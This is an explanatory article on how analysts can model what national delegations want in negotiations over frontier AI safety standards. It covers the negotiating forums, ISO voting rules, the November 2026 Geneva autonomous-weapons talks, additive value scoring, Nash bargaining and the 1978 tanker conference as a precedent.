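# Modelling what delegations want in international negotiations over frontier AI safety standards

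## What is negotiated, where and by whom

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A safety standard for these systems is an agreed document on how to test them, manage their risks or report on them. It is voluntary until a law or treaty makes it binding, which lawmakers can do by referring to it. Delegations, the teams that represent a state or a national standards body, negotiate the wording.

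As of late November 2026, the public record shows no single treaty negotiation on frontier AI safety standards. Delegations bargain in several forums at once, with different members and decision rules, while the United States and China also hold bilateral talks. A delegation may want different things in a technical committee and at the United Nations, so anyone modelling its preferences has to specify the forum.

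Much the same questions come up everywhere, including which systems the standard covers. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the American National Standards Institute, refers to the most advanced general-purpose systems. A policy brief, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), instead defines frontier AI as highly capable foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) with potentially dangerous capabilities. If a standard covers only the most advanced systems, a system drops out of scope once better ones appear, however dangerous it remains. A country whose developers trail the leaders by a year has an obvious reason to prefer this definition.

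Delegations have to settle whether the developer, a government institute or an outside laboratory runs the tests. They also have to settle what the developer reports (test results, accidents, changes to a model already in use), how fast and to whom, and who checks that the testing and reporting take place. European product law already offers a range of options for checking, from the manufacturer's own internal control to full quality assurance with a third party involved.

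### The forums

The most established forum is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), the joint AI subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Both are non-governmental organisations whose members are national bodies. SC 42 dates from 2017, and ISO lists ANSI as its secretariat and the European Commission and the OECD among the organisations in liaison with it. In August 2024 it had 39 participating and 26 observing members. The hosts expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts at its plenary in Singapore on 20–24 April 2026, according to IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). Singapore used the plenary to put forward a testing standard for generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8.

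Work on a standard in SC 42 begins with a proposal. If a majority of member countries approves it, experts in a working group write a working draft. From then on, each version goes out to the member countries for their opinions, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards. The committee can circulate successive committee drafts until it reaches consensus on the technical content. All ISO members then have twelve weeks to vote and comment on the draft international standard, according to training material from Standards Norway (2024). Participating members must vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative; otherwise, ISO explains, it goes back to the committee. Standards Norway describes the last stage, a yes-or-no ballot, as optional. ISO and the IEC have since issued the 2026 edition of their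 joint Directives, so a delegation should check the voting thresholds there.

Under the two tests, the number of negative votes needed to stop a text depends on who else votes, so a delegation has to canvass more than the members in the room. Suppose that all 39 participating members vote yes or no and nobody else votes. A vote of 26 to 13 would meet the two-thirds test but still fail, because more than a quarter of the votes are negative. Ten negative votes are enough to stop the text. If 21 other ISO members also vote, all in favour, the opponents need 14 votes, which would leave the text short of two-thirds of the participating members. Even a text that all 39 participating members support would fail if 14 national bodies that took no part in the drafting voted against it, since 14 of 53 votes is just over a quarter.

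SC 42 is slow. Committees typically revise a standard only every five years, although they may do so sooner, and SC 42 waits for members to propose work instead of setting its own agenda. Its standards still matter because the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status, as ISO/IEC (2026) note in the Directives.

Up to 2024 most of this work concerned AI in general. In June 2026 ANSI announced a project on frontier systems, run by the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), a US standards developer that ANSI accredits. Project INCITS 594202x is to produce a framework for managing the "unique risks" of frontier AI, such as advanced cyber and biological threats, across the whole risk management lifecycle. ANSI invited industry, government, academia and civil society to take part. Chris Meserole,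 executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, endorsed the project in the announcement. ANSI's programme also listed him as moderator of a July session on it with experts from Microsoft, the US standards agency NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The project is national, but a framework that American developers have already accepted would be a natural starting point for the US delegation in SC 42, so other delegations could read the drafts as early evidence of what it will want.

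In the European Union, negotiations over AI standards have legal stakes from the start. The European Commission sends the European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, a request listing which provisions of the AI Act (the EU's law on AI) need standards, and by when. National delegations in Joint Technical Committee 21 prepare the drafts. An annex maps each requirement to a legal provision, and consultants appointed by the Commission scrutinise the mapping. The text then goes through an enquiry and a formal vote in the national standards bodies. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, a company that follows it can claim a "presumption of conformity" with the corresponding legal requirements. The company still has to comply with the law, but it no longer has to defend its own method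 in detail. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a delegation that gets one changed to the other changes what companies must show. These standards cover AI systems broadly, and a cooperation agreement allows the work to run in parallel with that of ISO and the IEC.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly agreed by consensus to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to provide evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for discussion. Neither is tasked with writing technical standards. The United Nations' press account, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, shows that priorities already differed that day. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, pressed for capacity-building and a real part in shaping the rules. Denmark, speaking for the European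 Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Philippe Metzger, the head of the IEC, as saying of the mood there that "it's much more difficult to reach consensus."

The remaining group is the national AI safety institutes, state-backed technical bodies, some of which test frontier models themselves. By August 2024 the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had one, and many observers counted the EU's AI Office as an equivalent. The AI summit in Seoul that year proposed linking them in an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The name and list date from 2024, so a delegation should confirm both before planning around the network. The institutes have no vote in SC 42, where each country has a single representative body,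 but they can advise that body or get an expert nominated to a working group.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that the institutes should contribute more, and compares three possible groups of members for setting frontier AI standards. The Seoul signatories in the table are ten countries and the European Union, all fairly close to the United States.

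| Membership | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier systems |
| United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| All countries, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

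According to the brief, like-minded countries can agree quickly on how much risk to tolerate, but China and others may reject the result as the work of a rich countries' club. A forum that included both the United States and China could establish a minimum of mutual trust, if the United States overcame its suspicion of Chinese conduct in international organisations and China were willing to join a forum with American allies. SC 42 is the most widely accepted of the three forums but also the slowest. The brief treats the three as complements, since a small group could draft a standard and later submit it to SC 42.

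The ratings are informed judgements, not measurements, and one pairing looks doubtful. The brief assigns interpretability (methods for explaining how a model reaches its outputs) to the forum with the least expertise, yet reports that NIST thinks the topic needs more basic science. The brief's main point, that the choice of members strongly influences the outcome, is more convincing. A model of what a delegation wants should include where it wants to negotiate.

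### How a national position forms

India takes part in SC 42 by the usual route, a national "mirror committee" on AI. Through this committee, LITD 30 of the Bureau of Indian Standards, India gives its opinion on each draft. Companies in other countries can take part through similar routes, and national standards bodies often know less about AI than the companies they consult. The 2024 brief warns that industry may capture the resulting standards, and proposes the safety institutes as a counterweight.

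Governments can be much more directly involved in developing standards. At a press conference in November 2026, China's market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, said that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 of them foundational and 49 for particular sectors. It had worked with leading companies and research institutions on the foundational standards and coordinated 15 technical bodies on the rest. The count is the regulator's own, as reported by the state news agency Xinhua in *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The sector standards cover areas such as smart cities and manufacturing, so the total is a poor measure of work on frontier safety. The regulator's account does suggest an organised effort in which ministries, companies and laboratories prepare together.

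Under the Directives, national bodies are to settle their technical position at home early, taking account of all the interests in the country, and to make it known well before the final ballot. ISO/IEC call substantial new comments at a meeting counter-productive, because the other delegations cannot consult at home before they answer. A body without national consensus should consider abstaining. This rule makes it harder to infer preferences from votes, because an abstention may come from a country that does not care or from one where two powerful groups care a great deal and disagree.

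A delegate bargains both with counterparts abroad and with ministries, companies and experts at home. The American political scientist Robert Putnam described this in 1988 as a two-level game. A deal has to be acceptable at both levels, so the delegate can sign only what the home side would ratify. Putnam also argued that tight limits at home can help a delegate, who may win concessions by credibly claiming that the legislature would reject anything further. But if the limits are too tight, no deal is possible, and counterparts find it hard to tell whether a claimed limit is real or a bargaining tactic.

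### Five terms

An invented example is enough to define the terms. Delegations are discussing how soon a developer must report a serious incident with a frontier system, and one delegation comes from a country with several large developers.

Its **position** is what it says it wants on the issue: thirty days.

The delegation's **interest** is the reason for its position. Officials at home worry that an early report would reveal an unrepaired weakness to attackers. A confidential report to a single authority after ten days might address that worry just as well. A model that records only positions will therefore overlook workable deals.

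A delegation's **mandate** is its instructions on what it may propose and accept. Here the delegation may go down to ten days but may not agree to publish the developer's name.

A delegation's **reservation level** is the lowest score at which it prefers a package (one option chosen on every issue) to no agreement. If it rates packages from 0 to 100 and sets this level at 40, it should accept a package worth 45 and turn down one worth 35. Its mandate may not match this level, because a cautious ministry can easily forbid a deal that would leave the country better off than no agreement.

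The **zone of agreement** is the set of packages that every necessary party scores at or above its reservation level. If the deadline is the only issue, and one delegation can accept ten days or more while its counterpart can accept fifteen or fewer, the zone runs from ten to fifteen days.

The word "necessary" matters a lot in that last definition. Suppose a third delegation refuses anything shorter than twenty days. The zone is then empty if every party can block an agreement, but if the parties decide by vote, the first two may be able to go ahead with enough support from others.

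### Consensus, and the Geneva talks of November 2026

Delegations use "consensus" for two different rules. In ISO and the IEC, it means that the committee has resolved substantial objections, and a ballot with numerical thresholds follows. In many diplomatic conferences, it means that no state objects, so any state has a veto.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The treaty covers weapons rather than safety standards for general-purpose AI, but its review conference of 16–21 November 2026 is an unusually well-documented example of how the rule operates. An expert group had worked since 2024 under a cautious mandate, recorded by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the type of instrument. The group adopted its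 final report by consensus on 4 September. Campaigners wanted the conference to move straight to a one-year treaty negotiation, and in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) they accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed launching negotiations. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

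*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes almost hour by hour how the text changed. The majority proposed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the proposal's operative parts were all in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon the term "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, and hardly anyone seemed able to explain it. During the night it became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. The version on the screen at about two in the morning no longer specified whether the result would be binding, but it kept "negotiate" and a mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected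 to both. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and his account of the closed sessions is partly hearsay. Other accounts support its outline. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that diplomats told Reuters delegations spent the night on a handful of words, and that the conference president confirmed some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate".

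The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Delegates in the corridors called this a two-level game. They may have been right, but his statement fits a delegation with a narrow mandate just as well as one that found a narrow mandate useful, and no public evidence shows which it was.

The conference adopted a two-year process to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group may also recommend the instrument's legal status, including that of a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). That decision is also subject to a veto. The Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, published in the Los Angeles Times, makes the common point that any deal under the consensus rule is likely to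 reflect the lowest common denominator.

The majority gave up nearly everything it had asked for and still joined the consensus, most likely because its reservation level was low. Without an agreement, there would have been no mandate to continue within the convention. One diplomat from a country in favour of new law called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse", which roughly fits a package just above the reservation level. Some observers now want a separate process outside the convention. If that became a serious option, the majority would have less reason to accept a text this weak.

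The stronger text would have passed under SC 42's ballot rule. It had the support of 100 of the 128 parties, and the other 28, at just under 22 per cent, would have been too few to block it even if they had all voted against it. But a treaty adopted that way would not have bound states that refused to join it, which would probably have included Russia and the United States.

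## Writing a negotiation as issues, options and scores

In Geneva, delegations had to decide in the small hours whether a text without the word "negotiate" was still better than no text. A delegation can prepare for such decisions by working out what each possible text would be worth to it. Negotiation analysts do this by listing the issues and the options on each, then giving every option points.

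Analysts used this method for safety standards before the 1978 International Conference on Tanker Safety and Pollution Prevention, when they built a model with the American delegation. Spector (1993), in *Supporting Negotiations*, recounts that the Americans also played the delegates of 21 other countries. The analysts used the same criteria for every country and let only the weights differ. The model showed which issues were likely to cause trouble and why one American strategy would probably not lead to agreement.

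### The additive value model

In the additive value model, a delegation's score for a package is

V(package) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where n is the number of issues. The term v₁ is the value to the delegation of the option that the package contains on issue 1. By convention, the worst option on an issue has a value of 0 and the best a value of 100. Options in between get values that reflect how strongly the delegation prefers one to another. The weight w₁ is how much the delegation gains when issue 1 moves from its worst option to its best, relative to the other issues. If the weights add up to 1, V also runs from 0 to 100. Suppose testing has a weight of 0.6, and the package contains a testing option that the delegation values at 50. Testing then contributes 30 points.

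Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, compares weights to exchange rates, because a unit of value on one issue is not worth the same as a unit on another. A weight therefore applies only to a particular range of options. If a new draft halves the size of a testing fund, a delegation that wants the fund should lower its weight on that issue, even if it cares just as much about the fund's purpose. Morton considers it meaningless to ask in general which criterion is more important. A delegate can sensibly say whether she would rather win a particular fund or a particular reporting rule, though getting her to express that preference as a number takes skill.

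Weights cannot express a prohibition, because the formula lets a gain on one issue make up for any loss on another. If a delegation's mandate forbids mandatory reports, its analysts should remove every package that contains them before adding up points. Morton gives similar advice for decision-makers who refuse to trade one kind of harm against another.

### Four delegations and eight packages

In this invented example, four delegations, A to D, are negotiating who tests frontier systems, whether developers must report incidents, and whether to set up a testing fund for countries without laboratories. Each entry in the table is a weight already multiplied by a value.

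| Issue | Option | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | T0: the developer | 60 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| | T1: a national institute with foreign observers | 0 | 0 | 40 | 15 |
| Incident reports | R0: voluntary | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| | R1: mandatory | 25 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Testing fund | F0: no | 15 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| | F1: yes | 0 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Reservation level | | 55 | 60 | 45 | 50 |

Three issues with two options each make eight possible packages. The points measure what a package is worth to a delegation if the other delegations keep the agreement, so a delegation that doubts they will keep it will value the same text less.

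| Package | A | B | C | D | Who would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0-R0-F0 | 75 | 80 | 10 | 0 | A, B |
| T0-R0-F1 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 60 | A, B, D |
| T0-R1-F0 | 100 | 50 | 60 | 25 | A, C |
| T0-R1-F1 | 85 | 70 | 50 | 85 | All four |
| T1-R0-F0 | 15 | 30 | 50 | 15 | C |
| T1-R0-F1 | 0 | 50 | 40 | 75 | D |
| T1-R1-F0 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 40 | C |
| T1-R1-F1 | 25 | 20 | 90 | 100 | C, D |

If all four have to agree, the zone of agreement contains a single package, in which the developer runs the tests, reports are mandatory and there is a fund. It is nobody's first choice. B gives up 30 points on reports but keeps 70 on testing and the fund. D loses on testing, which it hardly cares about. C loses on testing and the fund, and accepts only because it gets what it wants on reports. Without the fund, B would fall from 70 to 50 and D from 85 to 25, and both would reject the deal.

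The delegations could easily miss this package if they took the issues one at a time. On reports, A, C and D would outvote B. On testing, the vote would be tied, because A and B want the developer while C and D want the institute. On the fund, it would also be tied, with B and D in favour and A and C against. A chair could break the two ties in four ways, three of which produce a package that at least two delegations like less than no agreement.

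The decision rule matters here as much as it did in Geneva. If the same four delegations were the only voters under SC 42's ballot rule, and each voted for any package it preferred to no agreement, T0-R0-F1 would also pass, even though C scores it at 0. The three votes in favour would meet the two-thirds test, and C's vote against would be exactly a quarter of the total, which the rule allows.

Real negotiations have more issues, but the arithmetic stays easy. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) uses the same format for a negotiation game with six parties and five issues. Each party has secret scores and a minimum threshold. A deal succeeds if it satisfies at least five parties, including the one that proposes the project and the one that pays for it. In the basic version, about 55 of the 720 possible deals succeed. Ten issues with three options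 each would give 59,049 packages. An ordinary computer can score these almost at once, but it is hard to assign the right points to each option.

### When one issue changes the value of another

Adding up the points makes sense only if the value of each option does not depend on the options chosen on other issues. But mandatory reports, for example, may be worth more to a delegation when outsiders also run the tests, because the outsiders can check what the developer reports. Suppose C values mandatory reports at 50 if the institute does the testing but at only 30 if the developer does. T0-R1-F1 then gives C 30 points, below its reservation level of 45, which rules out the only possible agreement. An analyst who asked C about reports without mentioning who would run the tests could miss this.

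Theorists call the precise version of this condition mutual preferential independence. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) defines it as the requirement that trade-offs among any group of issues not depend on the options fixed for the remaining issues. Where the condition holds, some additive formula will rank the packages correctly. In Dyer and Smith's *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), Smith asks whether this isn't enough to justify an additive model. Dyer agrees that it is, but has a reservation about value functions that analysts define separately for each attribute.

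An additive formula that gives C 40 points for the institute, 30 for mandatory reports and 10 for having no fund ranks all eight packages exactly as C does. But the analyst who asked about reports in isolation and wrote down 50 has the wrong additive model. If C had preferred voluntary reports whenever the developer did the testing, and mandatory reports otherwise, no additive formula could have ranked the packages correctly.

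Morton's usual remedy is to merge the issues that interact. Testing and reporting would become one issue with four options, which C would score at 90 for institute tests with mandatory reports, 40 for institute tests with voluntary reports, 30 for developer tests with mandatory reports and 0 for developer tests with voluntary reports. Analysts would then have a longer list of options to score. They can also use a formula that doesn't add the scores together. Health economists, for example, multiply length of life by a factor for its quality, since even perfect health is worth nothing if it lasts no time.

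Spector concedes that independence is very hard to achieve in modelling how negotiators think, and that decision-makers' reasoning is seldom simply additive. He argues that a model of subjective preferences should not be expected to have engineering precision, and that analysts should give negotiators only a ranking of the options. Wierzbicki, Krus and Makowski, in the volume that Spector edited, also regard any single value function as a rough approximation of what a decision-maker wants. A ranking is often enough for choosing among one's own proposals. But whether a package belongs to the zone of agreement depends on whether its score is above or below a threshold, so a difference of a few points can change whether it is included.

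### A wrong estimate and a new option

A delegation knows its own points reasonably well but has to guess everyone else's. Suppose A drew up the table and misread C. In fact, C gives 55 points to institute tests with foreign observers, 35 to mandatory reports and 10 to having no fund. Its score for T0-R1-F1 is then 35 instead of 50, ten points short of its reservation level. The only other package that A, B and D would all accept is T0-R0-F1, which C scores at 0, so no package is acceptable to everyone. A would go into the talks expecting a deal and might attribute C's refusal to bad faith.

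A would have seen the risk if it had done a sensitivity analysis, which means changing the figures to find out when the conclusion changes. T0-R1-F1 gives C only its points for mandatory reports, so C accepts the package if those points come to at least 45. A estimated them at 50, which left very little room for error, but D clears its reservation level by 35 points. A's analysts would have done better to spend another week on C's view of incident reports than on D.

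The delegations can also look for a new option, such as having a national institute run the tests without foreign observers. This option is worth 35 points to A, 40 to B, 30 to C and 8 to D. If the agreement also includes mandatory reports and a fund, all four can accept it.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation level | 55 | 60 | 45 | 50 |
| T0-R1-F1, first estimate of C | 85 | 70 | 50 | 85 |
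| T0-R1-F1, corrected estimate of C | 85 | 70 | 35 | 85 |
| Institute without observers, R1-F1, corrected estimate of C | 60 | 60 | 65 | 93 |

The new package would have suited C under the first estimate too, because mandatory reports alone were then worth 50 points to C. A delegation that is unsure about C's preferences therefore has a good reason to propose this package. But it gives A 25 fewer points, and the risk is now that B will refuse, because B scores exactly its reservation level. If B values the middle option at 39 instead of 40, the agreement collapses again.

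Spector used sensitivity analysis to find which preferences the parties to a real negotiation would have had to change, and by how much, before a compromise became possible. He modelled the United States, the European Community and the Group of 77 on the financial issues of the 1992 United Nations Conference on Environment and Development, taking their weights from public statements coded on a five-point scale. The United States would have had to move furthest, above all by dropping its demand to wait for more scientific certainty. The Group of 77 would have had to give up some of its insistence on preferential treatment. The study was finished only after the negotiation was over, so it shows what such an analysis can produce but not that it helps. It also treats the options as given and looks for changes in preferences, whereas in the invented example the new option works without any such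 change.

### Which agreement, when there are several

A package is Pareto efficient if no other package is better for at least one delegation and at least as good for all the rest. With the first estimate of C, six of the original eight packages are efficient. The two that combine institute tests with voluntary reports are not, because T0-R1-F1 is at least as good for everyone and better for most. If the delegations were discussing one of those two, they could all agree to drop it.

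Efficiency is a weak test, though. T1-R1-F0 is efficient because any change would lower C's score, yet B scores that package at 0. The parties need a further principle to choose among efficient packages. The best-known one for two-party negotiations comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which showed that, on certain assumptions, the two parties should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over no agreement.

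Suppose that A and B negotiate alone. There are three packages that both would accept.

| Package | A's gain over its reservation level | B's gain over its reservation level | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0-R0-F0 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| T0-R0-F1 | 5 | 40 | 200 |
| T0-R1-F1 | 30 | 10 | 300 |

Nash's rule picks T0-R0-F0, with developer tests, voluntary reports and no fund. It would pick the same deal if A had used a scale from 0 to 200 instead of 0 to 100. All of A's scores would double without any change in what it wants, and the three products would double as well. Adding up the two scores and taking the highest total gives a result that depends on the scale. On the original scale, that method picks T0-R0-F1, which has 160 points against 155 for each of the others, but if A's scores are doubled, it picks T0-R1-F1.

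Points are not comparable between delegations, because each delegation's scale has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. A score of 100 means that a delegation gets everything it wants on these three issues, but it does not measure how much the issues matter to that delegation. A country with five large developers and a country with none can both score 100. Nash gives an example in which Bill and Jack barter goods whose values add up. In his solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5, but that does not mean that Bill did better than Jack.

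Nash required a solution to meet three conditions. First, no other available outcome may be better for both parties. Second, if the available outcomes are symmetrical between the parties, the solution must be too. Third, if the parties would choose an outcome from a large set, they must also choose it from any smaller set that contains it. Because the units are arbitrary, Nash could stretch the two scales until the outcome with the largest product gave each party a gain of 1. No available pair of gains can then add up to more than 2, since some mix of that pair with (1, 1) would have a product larger than 1. All the available outcomes therefore fit into a square that is symmetrical between the parties and has one side on the line where the gains add up to 2. In that square, only (1, 1) meets the first two conditions, so it is the solution there. By the third condition, it is also the solution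 for the smaller set of available outcomes.

The mixing step needs lotteries, which Nash allowed but diplomats do not use. If A and B could toss a coin between T0-R0-F1 and T0-R1-F1, A would gain 17.5 points on average and B would gain 25. The product of these gains is 437.5, which is higher than the product for any single package. Without lotteries, the product can still rank the packages, but Nash's proof no longer guarantees that the top-ranked package is the only reasonable choice. Nash's scales also come from choices between gambles, whereas the additive value model relies on judgements about strength of preference. The two scales can differ for a delegation that dislikes risk.

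Nash also assumed that the parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. No delegation in SC 42 meets that description, so his solution is more useful as a benchmark for a fair bargain than as a forecast. Analysts often extend it to larger groups by multiplying everyone's gains and choosing the package with the highest product, but the original four-delegation example doesn't need this calculation, because only one package is acceptable to all.

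### Private preferences and a neutral program

Somebody has to know what every party wants to draw up tables like these with real figures. Negotiators are reluctant to reveal their trade-offs because the other side may exploit them. Chen and Underwood (1988), in *Integrative Analytical Assessment*, proposed that each side tell a neutral analyst instead. They tried this on a failed negotiation between the Detroit Edison Company and its subsidiary, Syndeco, over a contract to read electricity meters. They interviewed fifteen people, modelled both sides' preferences and searched for deals that would leave both better off. The two companies reached an agreement the following year, and both considered the assessment instrumental. Rival governments have far less reason to be frank with an analyst than a parent company and its subsidiary do.

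Software can do the analyst's job. In *Escaping the Multipolar Trap in Global Climate Negotiations*, Thiessen, Bunzl and Beaumont (2026) tested a program called Smartsettle Infinity on a simulated climate negotiation. They merged the usual negotiating blocs into six groups, such as the Global North, a China–Russia bloc and the small island states, and had AI agents play them. The issues included each group's emission cuts, the penalty for missing a target, access to technology, verification and a global climate fund. Each group had a weight for every issue and a value for every option, or a curve of values where the options were quantities. These preferences went into the program privately, so no group saw another's.

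In the program's first stage, the groups made blind bids on whole packages and settled on a provisional deal, the baseline. In the second, the program looked for the package that maximised the smallest relative gain any group made over this baseline. All six groups did better than under the baseline, and total benefits rose by about 30 per cent, to nearly a trillion dollars a year. When the researchers removed the climate fund, they found no package that the Global South and the other groups could all accept. Similarly, B and D leave in the invented example if there is no testing fund.

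The 30 per cent figure needs careful reading because Thiessen and colleagues deliberately stopped the bidding after three sessions, which left more room for improvement than a longer first stage would have. Adding up dollars also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the Global North as to the least developed countries. The rule for sharing the gains has a similar problem, because its percentages depend on where each party starts its scale. A rise from 50 points to 60 is a gain of 20 per cent, but if the party had started its scale 50 points higher, the same improvement would be a rise from 100 to 110, or 10 per cent.

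The researchers also acknowledge that they did not try to reproduce the behaviour of real diplomats, and that the preferences they used are simplified estimates based on public positions in late 2025. They claim only to have shown that a deal of this kind is feasible, and they suggest AI governance as one field where others might try the method. Thiessen invented Smartsettle, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

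The most important thing to test is whether governments would enter their preferences honestly. Thiessen and colleagues say that the program rewards accurate entries over posturing, but they supervised the preferences of all six groups, so nobody in the simulation had a reason to cheat. A search over private preferences can reward exaggeration. Suppose that A and B enter their scores in a program that applies Nash's rule. If both are honest, it picks T0-R0-F0, which B scores at 80. If B claims a reservation level of 78 instead of 60, the product of the two gains falls to 40 for that package and is 110 for T0-R0-F1, so the program picks T0-R0-F1, B's favourite. A rule that maximised the smaller of the two gains would switch in the same way. If A then exaggerates too, claiming 80 instead of 55, the program finds no acceptable package, although both delegations would actually accept any of three.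 The arithmetic would differ in Smartsettle, which measures gains from a baseline that the parties have already accepted, but the parties' own bids also shape that baseline.

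## Drawing preferences out of a national team

Delegation A gives developer testing 60 points, mandatory incident reports 25 and the absence of a testing fund 15. Officials do not have such figures ready, so an analyst has to draw them out of the negotiators and the ministries that instruct them, often with a technique called swing weighting.

### From ratings to weights

The team first lists the issues and agrees on the worst and best option for each. For A, the worst options are testing by a national institute with foreign observers, voluntary reports, and a fund. The analyst asks the team to imagine that the talks have ended with all three, and that it can change only one from worst to best. A's team would change testing first, so it rates this change, or swing, at 100. It then rates the other two swings relative to that one, giving 42 to mandatory reports and 25 to removing the fund.

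The ratings add up to 167. Dividing each rating by that total gives the weights.

| Swing | Rating | Rating ÷ 167 | Weight, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing: from institute with foreign observers to developer | 100 | 0.599 | 60 |
| Reports: from voluntary to mandatory | 42 | 0.251 | 25 |
| Fund: from yes to no | 25 | 0.150 | 15 |

Options between the extremes need values too. A's team places a national institute without foreign observers 58 per cent of the way from the worst testing option to the best. That makes it worth 58 per cent of 60 points, or about 35.

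Howard Raiffa, who helped found Harvard's Program on Negotiation, has teams rank options before they use any numbers, according to the outline of his textbook in *Negotiation Analysis Supplement* (2003). This is sensible, because numbers such as 42 and 25 aren't useful to a team that can't yet say whether it cares more about reports or about the fund.

People produce numbers like these easily, so the analyst has to check that the team means them. A's ratings imply that testing matters more than the other two issues together, since 100 is more than 42 plus 25. To check this, the analyst can offer the team a choice between two packages. One has developer tests, voluntary reports and a fund, and scores 60. The other has an institute with foreign observers, mandatory reports and no fund, and scores 40. If the team prefers the second, its rating for testing is too high. A finer check compares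 the first package with one that has an institute without observers, mandatory reports and a fund. Both score 60, so the team should find it hard to choose, and if everyone chooses immediately, at least one of the figures is wrong.

The team can find its reservation level in a similar way. It goes down the list of packages from best to worst and says whether it would sign each one. For this it needs a clear idea of what would happen without an agreement. A would sign either of the packages that score 60. It would refuse the package with voluntary reports, no fund and an institute without observers, which scores 50. Its reservation level is therefore between 50 and 60, and the figure of 55 is only the midpoint.

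### The 1978 tanker conference

The closest well-documented precedent in talks on safety standards is the American preparation for the International Conference on Tanker Safety and Pollution Prevention. Tankers used to fill some empty cargo tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out others, then discharge the oily mixture before reaching port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the loss at about 400 tons of oil per voyage for an average tanker.

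After the Argo Merchant disaster and several other tanker accidents, President Carter announced new measures on 17 March 1977. Sidney Wallace, a Coast Guard admiral who was one of two alternates to the head of the American delegation, described the episode in a talk in *Proceedings of Conference on Oil Tanker Transportation*, edited by Vernberg, Altekruse and Butler (1979). The United States wanted double bottoms, systems to prevent explosions in the tanks, a second radar, collision-avoidance aids, better steering, and segregated ballast tanks, which carry only seawater. But Carter's message allowed the negotiators to accept alternatives that gave the same protection, and this part of their mandate proved very important.

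Jacob Ulvila, a decision consultant, and Warren Snider of the Coast Guard described the preparations in *Negotiation of International Oil Tanker Standards* (1980). The team had little time, the measures were complex and the countries disagreed widely. The analysts built a value model that included the views of many of the countries, and refined it with the negotiators until the conference. Spector recounts that the Americans had played the other delegates, so the model contained one team's beliefs about the other countries. The method was also fairly new. Ward Edwards had written a guide to it, *How to Use Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement for Social Decision-Making* (1976), only eighteen months before the conference, with sponsorship from the Pentagon's research agency.

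The negotiators found the model useful for judging proposals, anticipating other countries' positions and coming up with compromises. They also used it to communicate with interest groups at home, several of which had places on the delegation. The delegates came from the Coast Guard, the Maritime Administration, two environmental agencies, Congress, the industry and an environmental law centre.

The conference opened in February 1978 with delegations from 62 countries and lasted two weeks. Among the developed countries, the United States and the United Kingdom were at opposite extremes. Wallace recalls that the talks nearly failed several times, and that only he and Admiral Benkert, the other alternate, were present when the delegation made its compromises. For new tankers, the Americans gave up double bottoms in return for segregated ballast tanks placed where they would protect the cargo.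 For existing tankers, they accepted crude oil washing, which cleans the tanks with crude oil instead of seawater, as an alternative to segregated ballast tanks. They also compromised on which existing ships between 20,000 and 40,000 tons the rules would cover. The conference adopted two new treaties and some fifteen resolutions.

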